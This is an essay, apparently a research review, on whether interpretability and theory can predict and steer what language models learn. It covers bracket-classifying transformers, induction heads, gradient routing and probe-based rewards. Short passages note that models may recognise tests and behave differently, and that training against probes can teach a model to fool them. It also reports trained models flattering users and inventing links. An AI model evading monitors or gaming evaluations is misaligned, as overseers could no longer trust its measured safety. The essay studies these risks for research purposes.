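Automated research may make human understanding seem even less necessary. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR ruled out growth in training computation as the reason and attributed much of the acceleration to AI. Pachocki thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pre-training as early as 2027, partly because researchers have often missed simple ideas for years.

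If an automated researcher finds a better training method, developers can use it without knowing why it works. Biderman and colleagues answer that this confuses optimisation with understanding, and that we would produce models faster while their failures remained poorly understood. According to Infobae, Anthropic similarly worries that automation could make development harder for its own researchers to understand and control. But automated researchers could also look for explanations, if somebody asks for them and can check the results. The acceleration METR found may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and these are the tasks on which trial and error should work best.

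Automation doesn't make the guesses free. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as trying ideas and seeing which ones work, and uses a model in which

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

Doubling the labour, human or artificial, then multiplies the speed of progress by only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 unless the computation for experiments grows as well. Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements have little benefit, or even do harm, in small runs and help only in large ones. Developers could save money by using a good theory to decide which experiments to skip.

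### Where the two sides disagree

If "improve on principle" means making better models deliberately, the argument fails, because developers have done so for years. The argument also wrongly assumes that understanding is all or nothing. Without a general theory, Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it, and Feng and colleagues worked out which layers should store a fact for a given kind of question, though these results came from small models or narrow tasks.

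The claim that tests can't reveal every failure is much stronger. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.03%. The developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03%, but a rate just under that would still produce nearly 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. This limit doesn't hold if future prompts come from a different distribution, or if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

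OpenAI accepts much of this. *How we measure alignment* states that nobody can test a model in every situation, and treats how well measurements generalise to unfamiliar situations as a central research question. The company also counts signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue or change a run. Intervening in this way requires no theory, but someone must first decide which signs to count.

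A theory wouldn't necessarily do better. Simon and colleagues expect the coming theory of deep learning to resemble physics and to describe "coarse aggregate statistics" of training. Such a theory could succeed by predicting loss and the best settings for a run, without predicting that training on insecure code would affect a model's marriage advice. The argument therefore depends on a theory of particular behaviours, which people who hope for a general theory of learning don't always have in mind.

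### Flight and medicine

Biderman and colleagues support their case with the history of flight. Early aircraft designers adjusted wings by trial and error, and flight became a predictable branch of engineering only after modern aerodynamics developed. Simon and colleagues use the same example, along with the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped inspire it.

The history of flight is good evidence that theory eventually helps, but not that ignorance blocks progress. Biderman and colleagues themselves say that the Wright brothers relied on tables of lift and drag they had measured in a wind tunnel, well before a full theory existed. Scaling laws are much like those tables, since they are also measurements that can guide design without a full theory.

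Biderman and colleagues also cite behaviourist psychology, which shaped behaviour without theorising about the mind, and medicine before the germ theory of disease, when doctors refined their treatments without knowing what caused illness. Medicine's problem was partly bad measurement. Patients recover or die for many reasons, so a doctor could bleed them for a whole career without finding out that it didn't help. Modern medicine often relies on controlled trials rather than explanations, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. But knowing the cause of a disease helped greatly in extending treatments to other diseases. Edward Jenner introduced vaccination against smallpox in 1796, but vaccines for other human diseases came only in the 1880s, after Louis Pasteur and others had begun to work with germs.

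The comparisons with flight and medicine apply to different parts of the problem. Trial and error works well when failures are quickly obvious, as when an aircraft can't fly or a model can't do mathematics. Rare or hidden failures are more like the effects of bloodletting, because a developer can apply a remedy, see test scores improve and still be wrong about whether it worked.

### What would count as evidence

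The case for theory would be much stronger if someone used it to predict a particular behaviour on unfamiliar inputs before training a model, and predicted it more accurately than experienced developers who had only the scores of earlier models. It would also be stronger if remedies based on a known cause worked in more situations than remedies found by trial and error with the same resources. The surprise at emergent misalignment shows that people with ordinary expertise can miss something large, but not that a theory would have predicted it.

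The case for engineering would be stronger if broader testing alone made serious surprises rarer from one generation of models to the next. It would also be stronger if an automated search found a training method that prevented failures beyond those used to select it.

Some evidence of this sort already exists. OpenAI found that models which scored better on one of its tests also tended to behave better in real use, although some of them respected warnings more often in use than in the test. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores (lower is better) fall as its recent models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret. The scores could fall because models have become safer or because they have learned to recognise tests, and more tests of the same kind would not show which.

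## Can a model's mechanisms predict what it will do on new inputs?

Suppose researchers examine the network trained on the arithmetic worksheet in the first section and report that it has a circuit for doing sums. The finding is useful only if that circuit still determines the answers when the problems change. If the network is counting instead, a developer who trusted the finding would leave the training data alone when it needed changing. Developers can't use a mechanism to decide what to change in training if it doesn't predict what the model does under distribution shift, which is why Biderman and colleagues put prediction before intervention and design.

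Explanations of a model can also look convincing for the wrong reasons. Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders find plausible features even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They propose testing an explanation on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but shortcuts should fail. The extra problem 6 + 3 is such an input for the worksheet.

### Two rules for brackets

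Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran this kind of test on 270 very small transformers. Each had to learn which strings of up to 40 brackets were valid. One rule that fits the training data is to count, accepting a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The other is to check the nesting, which also requires every closing bracket to have an earlier opening bracket to match. The difference is easiest to see from the depth at each position j:

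d(j) = opening brackets up to j − closing brackets up to j

Under the counting rule, the depth only has to end at zero. Under the nesting rule, it must also never fall below zero.

| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Accept | Reject | Final test only |

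Both rules gave the right label for every training string. The final test used 1,000 strings like the last one in the table, on which the rules disagree. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads per layer and the strength of weight decay. They trained each version 15 times, with different starting weights and data order each time.

All the models classified at least 99% of new strings of the familiar kind correctly, but they differed widely on the final test. Sixty-six accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to what the nesting rule requires. Many others fell in between. Twelve accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one, a shortcut they didn't use on familiar strings, where it would have caused many mistakes. Li and colleagues think the shortcut was left over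 from early training, because it survived only in one-layer models without weight decay. If so, a leftover circuit with no visible effect in ordinary tests can still determine what a model does on new inputs.

They then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention heads, the units that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. They looked for heads that, as the model gives its verdict, put more attention on all the positions with negative depth than on any other position, or less on all of them. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that had both kinds of position.

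Models that had a hierarchical head when tested on familiar strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. Among models with the same number of layers and weight decay, wherever behaviour varied widely, the median model without such a head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of those with one, so these settings alone don't explain the link. No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. However, this evidence compares groups of models and doesn't provide a forecast for each one.

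### A sign that works against the rule

To check whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, as they appear to, Li and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling part of a model to see what changes. They made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens and ran the final test again.

The effect of ablation depended on the kind of hierarchical head. Negative-depth detectors attend to positions where the depth is below zero, which break the nesting rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less well after ablation, as expected if the heads helped to implement it. Sign-matching heads attend to positions where the depth has the same sign as at the end of the string. Models with these heads followed the rule better after ablation, so the heads had apparently been suppressing the rule, even though their presence was evidence that a model would follow it.

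This contrast appeared when Li and colleagues classified the heads by what they did on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings became negative-depth detectors on unfamiliar ones. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, disabling either kind tended to reduce accuracy. They also disabled all the heads together, so others may have contributed, although disabling one at a time gave the same result in weaker form.

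On familiar strings, ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.5% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on the final test. Someone who ran ablations only on familiar data, as is usual, would have concluded that attention hardly mattered.

A sign is enough to choose between finished models or decide which to test more carefully. But changing a model requires knowing the cause, because strengthening a sign-matching head might weaken the nesting rule. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise warns that accurate prediction alone doesn't establish a mechanism that anyone can manipulate. Li and colleagues defend the use of signs by comparing their method to twin studies, from which geneticists learn a great deal without editing genes. However, the method needs a population of models, and a company that spends heavily on a single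 training run doesn't have 270 results to compare.

### Descriptions that fit only familiar inputs

Researchers usually simplify a model to understand it, and the simplified version may match the original only on familiar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers that predicted closing brackets of 20 types. The researchers compressed the numbers that one attention head uses to decide where to attend, keeping as few as four dimensions. On familiar kinds of string, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements of brackets, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

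That simplification made the model look worse at generalising than it was. Another simplification, which assumed that the head attends only to the highest-scoring position, made the model look better than it was. The simplified model matched the original in every test except the one with brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java code and tested on completing code in other languages. The gap was widest for predictions that depend on a precise operation, such as closing a bracket or repeating a variable's name.

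Newer tools have the same weakness. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B became less faithful as the text became less like the text used to fit them. Faithfulness fell least on text from a different period, and more on adversarial text or text from a different field. *Certified Circuits* (2026) partly remedies this in image classifiers by leaving out the parts of a circuit that are sensitive to such shifts. The circuits found on ordinary and shifted pictures then overlap more.

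### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to read

Two models can behave alike even though the behaviour is much easier to detect in one model's activations than in the other's. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to make 61 models of about a billion parameters, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

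One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They applied it to prompts unrelated to the quirk, so finding the quirk meant predicting how the model would behave on other inputs. The oracle's success depended heavily on the training method, the quirk, the base model and the source of the training data. It usually did worst, or nearly worst, when the researchers had built the quirk into one of the model's ordinary training stages instead of adding it afterwards. It also did badly on models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers, identifying it 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained on it directly. Mixing in unrelated training data did not consistently hide the quirk. It made the quirk harder to find in two comparisons, easier in two and about equally hard in four.

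These results matter for emergent misalignment because researchers have mostly studied it by fine-tuning finished models on narrow data. The persona features that were a clear warning sign in those models might be a weaker one if the same trait arose during ordinary training. Failing to find a trait in the activations is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't have it. However, these results come from very small models, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison with large models or with dangerous behaviour.

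### Induction heads

The best-confirmed mechanism in language models is a simple form of copying. If a text contains "Uriah Hawthorne" and later "Uriah" again, an induction head makes "Hawthorne" more likely to come next. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records in each token's activations which token came before it. The activations for "Hawthorne" therefore record that it followed "Uriah". When "Uriah" reappears, the induction head uses this record to attend to "Hawthorne" and raise its probability. Researchers at Anthropic described the circuit in 2021 and 2022.

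Induction heads should work on any tokens, so they are easy to test on new inputs. In the standard test, a model reads a random sequence of about 50 tokens twice. It has almost certainly never seen the sequence, but with working induction heads it should predict the second copy from the first. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that models learn to do this, and that their accuracy always jumped shortly after the heads appeared. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracked a small model's training with a different method and found the same circuit.

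The timing is regular too. Let B be the number of sequences in each training step and C the number of tokens in each sequence. According to Aoyama and colleagues, the heads appear after about N tokens, where

N = 574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

With C = 1,024, the formula gives about 46 million tokens for B = 16 and 407 million for B = 512. The larger batch uses far more text but needs fewer steps, about 780 instead of 2,800. The formula's figures had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed ones in models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The researchers fitted the formula to finished runs, so these figures are not forecasts, but a developer could use the formula to make them.

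They also found that the heads never formed when training sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, and were weaker when the training text contained fewer repeated pairs of tokens.

Researchers still dispute how much induction heads explain. The Anthropic researchers argued that these heads are the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. Later work found that a different set of heads is responsible for most of this learning when the prompt contains worked examples. So finding induction heads in a model is a good reason to expect it to copy "Hawthorne", but a weaker reason to expect it to learn a new task.

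A simplified account of an induction head can also understate how well the head generalises, as it did when Friedman and colleagues compressed one in one of their code models. The simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in a language that was new to it.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) asks which findings about one model should hold for another. Trott examined previous-token heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, training nine copies of each from different random starting points. The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all of them, after roughly 1,000 steps or two billion tokens, though slightly earlier and more strongly in larger models. Their positions varied much more, and even copies of the smallest model formed them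 in different layers. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. Still, a training method that targets one head in one layer would probably have to locate that head again in every new model, while one that targets a particular moment in training might carry over.

### Changing a mechanism while the model learns

A more demanding test is to alter a mechanism during training and see whether the later ability changes as predicted. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) did this with BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. Some of BERT's attention heads attend to grammatically related words. For example, when BERT has to predict "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". This syntactic attention appeared abruptly in training, and soon afterwards the model became much better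 at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

To find out whether the ability depended on the attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training error:

L_total = L + λ · (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Error in filling blanks | Grammar test |
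|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Discouraging syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the model needs it to learn grammar. But encouraging it made the model much worse at filling blanks and no better at grammar. Discouraging it briefly at the start helped slightly, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns better with a short head start. When they discouraged syntactic attention for too long, however, it never fully developed. Knowing that the model needed syntactic attention was not enough to determine how much of it was best, or when.

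The strength of syntactic attention also did not correlate with the model's ability across ordinary runs with different random starting points. By contrast, sign-matching heads helped to distinguish models that followed the nesting rule, even though the heads worked against that rule.

### Checking a known mechanism on new inputs

If researchers already know the steps a model uses to solve a task, they can check whether it follows them on a new input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 8B in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price was between two limits. Earlier research had found that models solve this by comparing the price with each limit and combining the results, and Huang and colleagues located the results of the two comparisons in the model's activations.

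For each new question, the researchers copied the model's intermediate results into several questions that it had already answered correctly. If the answers to those questions changed as the known steps implied, the model had probably carried out those steps on the new question, so they predicted that it had answered the new question correctly.

The researchers scored this check by the chance that it would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On familiar price questions, the check scored 0.907 and a probe trained to recognise right answers scored 0.955. When they changed the format of the currency, the probe fell to 0.627 and the check only to 0.856. The model's own confidence scored 0.631. The check was the best method in eight of ten such shifts.

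Using the mechanism to predict whether an answer was right worked less well where researchers knew only part of the mechanism. On familiar questions from MMLU, which have little in common except their multiple-choice format, it did no better than using the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues also found activations that strongly affected the answer but predicted poorly whether it was right. They suggest that the model computes these activations easily even when it makes a mistake later.

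This check uses the activations that a new question produces, so developers can run it only once they have the question. It can flag doubtful answers without an answer key, but developers can't use it to predict which unforeseen questions the model will get wrong.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, rank whole models without using any examples of the new inputs, though so far only image classifiers. They extract a circuit for each class of object in different styles of picture, then calculate

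score = average similarity of same-class circuits − average similarity of different-class circuits

One score is high if a model uses much the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs and cartoons, and a different circuit to recognise horses. Across 48 models, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy on an unseen image style was 0.88, against 0.58 for the best of three measures that compare activations. The researchers also prove that the score will rank models in the same order as their accuracy does if it covers enough styles. But the proof assumes most of what is in question, that models which generalise better always have higher scores.

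Researchers can therefore make only fairly modest predictions at present. They can estimate when a simple, common component will form, and which of many similar small models is more likely to generalise. They can also spot many of a model's mistakes on altered versions of a task whose solution they already understand. They have no comparable method for a single large model in a situation nobody has thought to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still lists detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability.

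## Can internal measurements choose what a model learns?

Even if developers can't predict what a model will do in an untested situation, they might manage the easier task of using internal measurements to see what a piece of training data would change in the model, and accepting only part of that change. Preventative steering and concept ablation do this for a trait chosen in advance. Other methods aim to let developers choose among everything the data would teach, by acting on the gradient, the reward or the data itself.

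### Dissecting a gradient

McGrath's example, in the essay that set out Goodfire's plans in February 2026, is a text that does basic mathematics in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at mathematics, but it also makes the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire scores each feature of a sparse autoencoder by how far training on the text would push it:

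score = average over tokens of a · (d · u)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is its activation at a token, and u is the direction in which the activations at that token would have to move to reduce the error. (The essay uses the gradient itself, which is −u, so its signs are reversed.)

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, with mathematics along the first and pirate speech along the second, and the text has two tokens.

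| Token | u | Mathematics: activation | Mathematics: score | Pirate speech: activation | Pirate speech: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | (0.5, 0.1) | 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| "arr" | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Average | | | 0.53 | | 0.93 |

By this measure, the text pushes the model more towards pirate speech than towards arithmetic. Goodfire's actual analysis also found lessons that nobody would have looked for, such as a push towards encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So". Software can label the features automatically, so McGrath imagines a second language model that reads the list of features for every training example and uses written principles to choose what the first model should learn.

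However, a feature that is inactive throughout the text scores zero, even if training would push strongly towards it. A trait that emerges only gradually during training would therefore be missing from the list at first.

Choosing from the list is also harder than reading it. The obvious method is to delete the pirate part of the gradient, so that (0.1, 0.6) becomes (0.1, 0). In the podcast episode The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, McGrath explains that this works very poorly because many parts of the network can produce pirate speech. Suppose the amount of pirate speech in the output is h + v, where h comes from the layer with the deleted gradient and v from later layers. If the data fit best when the total is 1, the error is

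(h + v − 1)²

Deleting the gradient for h keeps h at 0, but the gradient for v is then 2(v − 1), which is zero only when v = 1. So the later layers learn to supply all the pirate speech, and the trained model talks like a pirate as much as it would have without the deletion. Preventative steering avoids this because it removes the remaining error instead of blocking one way of reducing it.

Deleting an unwanted direction from an update can also damage the wanted lesson. A sparse autoencoder has more features than the activations have dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If the pirate direction were (0.6, 0.8), removing it from a purely mathematical update of (1, 0) would leave (0.64, −0.48). The update would lose 36% of its mathematical component and gain an unwanted component perpendicular to it.

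McGrath writes that some algorithms can learn the mathematics without the pirate speech, but the essay doesn't describe one or give any results. The dissection is a way of interpreting gradients. Selective learning based on it is so far only a claim by a company that sells interpretability tools.

### Confining a lesson to one part of the network

Another approach lets the model learn the unwanted lesson, but only in a part of the network that developers can delete afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, give each training example a mask that controls which parts of the network it can change. In its simplest form, the usual training step becomes

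w ← w − η · m · ∂L/∂w

where m is 1 if the example is allowed to change the weight w, and 0 if it isn't. (Cloud and colleagues actually apply their masks to the gradient as it passes backwards through the activations.) The method needs labels for the data but no features or probes, so it controls where a model learns something without measuring anything inside it.

Routing is useful when developers have labelled only some of the unwanted data. If they had labelled all of it, they could leave it out. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the activations. Afterwards, that dimension was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they hadn't routed. They call this absorption, and suggest that the routed examples create a feature in the chosen place, which then helps to predict related unlabelled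 text and so leaves less error to make the model learn the same thing elsewhere.

One test of routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. The aim was a model that could handle every story except those. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, routing the labelled ones to extra neurons and then deleting those neurons removed more of the model's ability to handle tree stories than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data. When all of them were labelled, filtering made that ability hardest to restore by retraining. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the more data was routed, the worse it got.

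The evidence from a larger model is weaker. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the error more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After a brief repair on ordinary text and retraining on two virology examples, the error was still 0.03 higher on ordinary text and 0.18 higher on virology text. An increase of 0.18 means that the typical probability of the right token fell by about a sixth, so the model had lost only some of its knowledge of virology.

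They also tried routing in reinforcement learning, where an agent on a small grid was supposed to reach diamonds and avoid ghosts. The reward differed between the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see which ones. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts in those episodes and go to nearby ghosts in the others. They then routed the labelled episodes into separate diamond and ghost modules and used only the diamond module. With labels on 5% of squares, this worked as well as the other methods did with six times as many. However, the grid had only 25 squares, and a language model may not behave coherently after a module is deleted.

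In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only a reserved set of weights. For some of the other articles, the researchers switched those weights off so the model learned to work without them. Articles with uncertain labels trained the whole network.

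The model was meant to be bad at biology, and it was worse at it than models trained on filtered data with the same error on other subjects. This held even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The method used about 6% more computation. Restoring the deleted knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 85 to 92 million after filtering and 13 million after a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model. In a separate experiment, less information from unlabelled examples leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these models are tiny, so the trend may not hold for larger ones.

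*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) puts dangerous knowledge in modules that a developer can switch on for trusted users and off for everyone else. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts routing to models made of many "experts", only a few of which process each token. Hazardous text trains only designated experts, which the model can't use on general text during this training. Cloud is an author of both the Wikipedia study and the work on modules, so neither is an independent replication. The Wikipedia study also found that the original version of routing did worse than the new one.

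Routing would be based on internal measurements if the labels came from the model's activations rather than from a person or a separate classifier. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tries this and concludes that it can work, but not in realistic conditions. It also points out that the earlier studies varied how many labels were missing, but not how many harmless examples were mislabelled. Such false alarms could matter more for routing, because they would send useful knowledge to the part of the model that gets deleted.

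### Working back from structure to data

In patterning, an approach associated with the mathematician Daniel Murfet, researchers decide what internal structure they want a model to have, then work out which training data would produce it. Interpretability researchers usually train a model first and then look for structure in it.

The idea is easiest to see for small changes. Let x be the mixture of training data and S a list of measurements of the model's internal structure. Researchers first measure a table of responses, R, which gives the effect of each kind of data on each structure:

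ΔS ≈ R · Δx

They then solve for the data:

Δx ≈ R⁻¹ · ΔS

Suppose that adding one unit of repetitive text strengthens a model's induction heads by 2 and an unwanted shortcut by 1, while adding one unit of forum posts strengthens the heads by 1 and the shortcut by 3. To strengthen the heads by 1 without changing the shortcut, a developer would add 0.6 units of repetitive text and remove 0.2 units of forum posts. The effect on the heads is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1, and the effect on the shortcut is 1 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.

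This use of internal measurements is more ambitious than picking data by their effect on a behavioural test, as Wen and colleagues did with the rising sums, and it requires much more knowledge. Researchers have to be able to measure the structure and know that it will produce the right behaviour on new inputs. The responses may also change as training continues or when the change in data is large. Goodfire names patterning as an inspiration for its methods but reports no results from it.

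### A probe as the reward

Checking the facts in a long essay usually requires searching the web, so using it as a reward in reinforcement learning is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, a Goodfire study, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a cheap substitute. They worked with Gemma 3 12B, Google's open 12-billion-parameter model, and about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history.

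First, they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, pick out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and look them up. They trained probes to reproduce these verdicts from Gemma's activations. Whenever the probes flagged a claim as probably made up, Gemma had to reconsider it and either maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, graded the retractions and corrections. The reward was

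reward = legibility × relevance × probe's score

with the original Gemma judging the first two.

Training against a probe can be dangerous because, if the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the weights can change so that the activations satisfy the probe while the text stays just as false. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text. The trained model's weights could then affect the score only through the words it produced. This makes the probes harder to fool, but the trained model could still learn wording that the frozen copy overrates. In this experiment, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which suggests that training had not made its activations unreadable. Whether anyone should train on interpretability tools at all is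 disputed.

Hallucinations, meaning made-up claims, fell by 58%. Most of this reduction depended on keeping the probes running while the model answered questions:

- 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 came from the retractions and corrections themselves.

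The 58% reduction also required generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose among them. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% in the untrained Gemma. So training helped a good deal, but a developer who trained the model this way and then switched off the probes would get only the 10% reduction. The monitoring caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model mishandled 42% of those.

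The best evidence that the activations were useful comes from a comparison with Gemma's own written judgement. Given 256 candidate corrections from the untrained model, the probes chose successful ones nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did when it graded them from 1 to 10. The activations apparently held information about which corrections were good that Gemma couldn't express in its grades. Prasad and colleagues also estimate that the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818, whereas having Gemini check each claim would have cost about $344,000.

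The table shows what happened to some of the model's other abilities.

| Test | Google's published score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 71.9 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 85.7 | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 83.8 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 94.4 | 72.3 | 73.0 |

The scores hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU. But the original model scored 23.3 on MATH in the researchers' set-up, while Google reports 83.8. Their test therefore captured little of the model's mathematical ability and might not have detected a loss. The trained model still made about 63 checkable claims per answer, so it did not become more accurate by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time.

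Gemini supplied the verdicts used to train the probes and also graded the final results, so any consistent errors in its judgement would make the method look better than it is. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but the company produced all of these figures itself.

### Forecasting what preference data will teach

The probe method changes the reward for a behaviour that developers already want to fix. Goodfire's predictive data debugging, released in June 2026, is meant to find behaviours that developers haven't thought of. It applies to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Training makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. It also reinforces other traits the preferred answers share, such as length or emojis.

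In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 such pairs used to train the Olmo models. They ran both answers in each pair through a model that had not yet undergone preference training and recorded which sparse autoencoder features each answer activated. They then grouped the pairs by topic, ignoring which answer was preferred, and compared the features of the preferred and rejected answers within each group.

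Suppose that, among pairs about crimes in fiction, a refusal feature appears only in the preferred answer in 10% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 60%. The balance is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. If the balance in the rest of the data is +0.05, the score for this topic is

Δ = −0.50 − 0.05 = −0.55

and the forecast is that training will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the balance elsewhere matters because preferred answers tend to be longer, which makes most features more likely to appear in them.

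To test the forecasts, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how its features changed. Forecasts for the whole dataset matched the changes well (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match). Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because each kind often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The result is impressive, but predicting these changes is easier than forecasting how a model will generalise to new situations. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so they tested what the model learned from the data but not how it would behave on other kinds of prompts. An R² of 0.9 on this test doesn't show that the method could have predicted that a model trained on insecure code would praise Nazis. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also argues that the method beats having a language model read the dataset, because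 a reader can only guess what another model will learn. That is plausible, but the main experiments don't compare the two.

The forecasts revealed problems that ordinary tests would probably miss. Some of Dolci's preferred answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction, and training on the dataset did make models easier to misuse. The trained model also flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions, though its general level of flattery hardly changed. It included more links in answers on sensitive subjects, and almost all the links were invented. It also learned from another group of pairs to write enthusiastically about characters who kill fish by passing gas in a pond.

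Goodfire has also traced behaviour back to training data once training was finished. For OLMo 2 7B, it compared the activations of the checkpoints before and after preference training on prompts where their answers differed, and used the difference to look for the training examples responsible for the behaviour. The newer method needs only the earlier checkpoint, so a developer can use it before preference training.

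### Changing what the data teach

Once a developer has found an unwanted lesson, there are several ways to remove it, including filtering the data, steering during training and inoculation prompting. Bhalla and colleagues also adjust the reward directly:

r′ = r − λ · s

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted trait and λ sets the size of the correction. In theory, preference training multiplies the probability of each answer by something proportional to exp(r/β), where β limits how far the model can move from its starting point. If emojis add 0.5 to an answer's reward and β is 0.5, training makes an answer with emojis e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely relative to the same answer without them. Subtracting 0.5 from its reward brings this factor back to 1.

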